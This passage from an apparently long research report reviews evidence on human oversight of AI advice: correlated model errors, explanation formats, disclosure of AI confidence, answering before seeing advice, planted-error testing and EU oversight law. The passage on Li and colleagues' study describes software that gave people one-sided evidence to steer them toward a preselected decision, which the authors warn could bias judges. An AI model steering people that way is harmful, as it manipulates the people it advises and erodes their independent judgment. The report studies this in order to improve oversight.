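If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will jointly accept 1%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, using one method of reading their internal activity, and this would raise the joint rate to 4.2%. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation to 0.26, which would lower the rate only to 3.3%. The measured benefit was proportionally smaller, as pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second method showed no benefit. These were open models judging simple claims, so the percentages will not carry over to a hospital, but mixing developers is clearly a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

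Models also make similar errors in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models are more alike. But more accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared errors could still fall.

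### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let people check the AI's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

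| What GPT-4 gave | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges separate cases with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

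Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. The comparison with the list of five supports this, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis does not. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about the same share of wrong diagnoses as those who saw only the diagnosis, but a larger share of correct ones. The reasoning therefore seems to have reduced under-reliance without changing over-reliance.

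GPT-4's answers were also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points that separated the two groups. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But the advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. These comparisons rest on very few mistakes, because GPT-4 got four of the 20 cases wrong with step-by-step reasoning and five without.

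The list of five diagnoses encouraged over-reliance the most, although it looks the most cautious. In three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was lower on the list. Radiologists may not have considered a sixth possibility because the list seemed complete, but that cannot explain why so many chose the top diagnosis over the other four.

More explanation does not necessarily help people judge when to rely on an AI's recommendation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, asked people to predict either someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, and gave them a recommendation from a simple statistical model. GPT-4 commented on how each fact about the person, such as their education, might have affected the model's prediction. Some participants saw all the comments at once, while others saw them one at a time and had to agree or disagree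 with each. Neither arrangement significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

The researchers then adapted the comments to each participant. Their software estimated what the participant would decide alone and combined that with the model's recommendation to produce a "target" answer. It then chose comments to steer the participant towards the target, taking into account their reactions to earlier comments. In the income task, the first comment supported the model's recommendation 66% of the time when the recommendation matched the target, and 5% of the time when it did not.

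The software selected when participants should follow the model and gave them one-sided evidence for that choice. This reduced over-reliance in both tasks. It had no significant effect on under-reliance compared with the other ways of presenting the AI's advice, and it improved accuracy significantly over the plain recommendation only in the income task. It is doubtful that participants became better at judging the AI, since the software had already made the choice for them. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups.

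In the pension experiment, too, written reasons had no clear effect on how far savers followed the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Disclosing strengths and weaknesses

A developer can also tell users where a system tends to fail. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, August 2025) tested this on 272 people who judged whether someone earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 80% of the 40 cases. One group saw only its predictions, and another also learned its overall accuracy. A third saw its confidence in each prediction, and a fourth saw how accurate it was for similar people, which the researchers worked out by training a second model on the AI's mistakes.

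| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Predictions only | 79.0% |
| Predictions and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Predictions and confidence | 82.5% |
| Predictions and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, and they scored slightly above the 80% they would have got by always following it. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy made little difference. This suggests that the traffic light contributed more than the benchmark figure to the result of the 2026 physician trial, though the tasks were very different.

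Disclosure reduced under-reliance. People who saw either the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people had about twice the odds of following a correct prediction as those who saw only the predictions. The effect on over-reliance depended on whether the figure was misleading. The researchers chose eight AI errors, four with a low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. A low figure reduced the odds of following an error by about 40–45%, while a high accuracy figure raised them by 88% and a high confidence figure nearly tripled them. Across all eight errors, over-reliance did not change significantly.

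This kind of disclosure therefore reduces over-reliance when it flags an error but increases it when it misses one. It reduces over-reliance overall only if it flags most of the errors, and the second model was right just 66% of the time about whether the first had made a mistake.

### Answering before seeing the AI

Other remedies try to make people think harder instead of giving them more information. The best-known early test is *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Participants chose which ingredients to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful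 thinking.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback when they tested the method on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The study was small, but it varied the timing directly, and it supports the idea that dermatologists ignored so much good advice partly because they had just committed to an answer.

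Spitzer and colleagues cite similar findings that diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little if they arrived afterwards. Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion is therefore a reasonable rule where the AI is no better than the person, or where an independent second opinion matters more than speed. The rule is likely to do harm where the AI is much more accurate.

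Having people answer before they see the advice does not reliably prevent over-reliance. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, yet when the advice about the jars was bad, those who received ordinary advice still moved their answers towards it 85% of the time. Li and colleagues found no benefit from asking participants to agree or disagree with each of GPT-4's comments, which was also meant to make them reflect.

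### Training, coaching and feedback

General training alone has worked poorly. Physicians in Pakistan still followed AI advice containing planted errors after a 20-hour course. Clinicians at Penda Health left half as many red alerts unresolved after coaching and feedback, but the company also made the software faster, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

Better feedback would tell each person how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The first rate is hard to measure because a good system seldom gives wrong advice. An employer may need about 96 examples of wrong advice to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often one clinician follows it. Reviewers judged 4.2% of Penda's red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, collecting 96 examples would take about 2,300 red alerts for each clinician, and someone would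 have to work out which ones were wrong.

Planted errors also solve this problem outside the laboratory. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into passengers' bags so that supervisors can measure how many each screener finds. A bank or benefits office could do the same with test files that contain a wrong AI recommendation. It would have to give equal weight to whether staff accept sound recommendations, or they could score well by rejecting everything.

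### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Its AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, determine whether they qualify for public benefits or help courts apply the law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

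- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The human oversight required depends on the risk, the context and how far the system acts on its own. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

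These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed above. For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

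Organisations already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay is also meant to give the EU's standards bodies time to spell out how providers can comply. The standards matter because Article 14 says little about how well oversight has to work. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. An overseer who rejected every recommendation would meet its description of someone free to override the system.

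Experiments give some idea of what the duty could achieve. Making people aware of the danger seems to do little by itself, as the Joint Research Centre found when it warned participants about a discriminatory AI. Letting people override an algorithm does not ensure that they do it well either, since most judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The design requirement has the best support, because several trials found that changing what people see changed how well they used the AI. A provider could meet that requirement with a tested signal or an untested explanation, and the standards will have to specify whether both are acceptable.

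### Rules for clinical software and finance

Some sector rules already apply, and they too depend on assumptions about how people behave. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, but only if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. This makes the chance to review the reasons a safeguard, but radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment could read GPT-4's reasoning and still followed 30% of its wrong diagnoses.

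In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A lender might once have avoided this rule by having an employee sign off on each credit score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Which rules apply therefore depends partly on how much people rely on the score. If a lender's staff almost always follow the score, it may legally count as the decision, even if following it is the most accurate policy.

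An EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. They can ask for an explanation, put their own case and have the decision reviewed. In lending studies, human discretion helped most when the human had information that the AI lacked, and the borrower may supply such information. But the reviewer will usually know that the system has refused the applicant. Only people with a complaint will ask for a review, so reviews can correct wrongful refusals but will not find loans that the lender should never have made.

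US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, whether or not they used an AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that the management of a firm giving investment advice remains responsible for decisions made with AI. Neither rule covers when staff should follow a recommendation, but both give a firm that uses AI a reason to check whether the AI's recommendations are sound.

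### Ben Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, protect officials' discretion or require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on. The evidence suggests that people are bad at judging algorithmic advice, and that explanations and training do not reliably make them better. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. They also shift the blame for a system's mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the official who failed to catch them.

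Many later results support the first part, but it is too sweeping as a claim about people in general. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County and the law students reviewing court files did catch mistakes, and both groups had information they could check the advice against. How well people can oversee these systems seems to depend heavily on whether they have such independent information, and a law could require that they be given it.

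Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough insight into the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. This narrows their disagreement with Green, who objects to policies that assume these conditions hold. An official with four minutes for each file may have the power to override a recommendation but lacks the insight to know when she should.

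Another reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of having a person involved. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes several others, such as treating the people affected with dignity, slowing down a process or giving someone responsibility for the result. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to involve a person, but it does not resolve Green's worry about false security. An agency should not count someone it employs to listen to claimants as a safeguard against the software's errors unless it has tested whether that person catches them.

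Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. The experiment with law students shows that such evidence can be gathered, and the court where the researchers plan their year-long study could learn whether its own staff do as well as the students.

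An agency that runs a trial before adoption would need to keep measuring afterwards, because vigilance can fade, as it did among Anthropic's testers. It could give each official two flawed test files a week, mixed with sound ones, and withdraw the test files before they affected anyone. After a year it would have 104 flawed examples for each official, about as many as it needs to tell whether that official is still catching mistakes.
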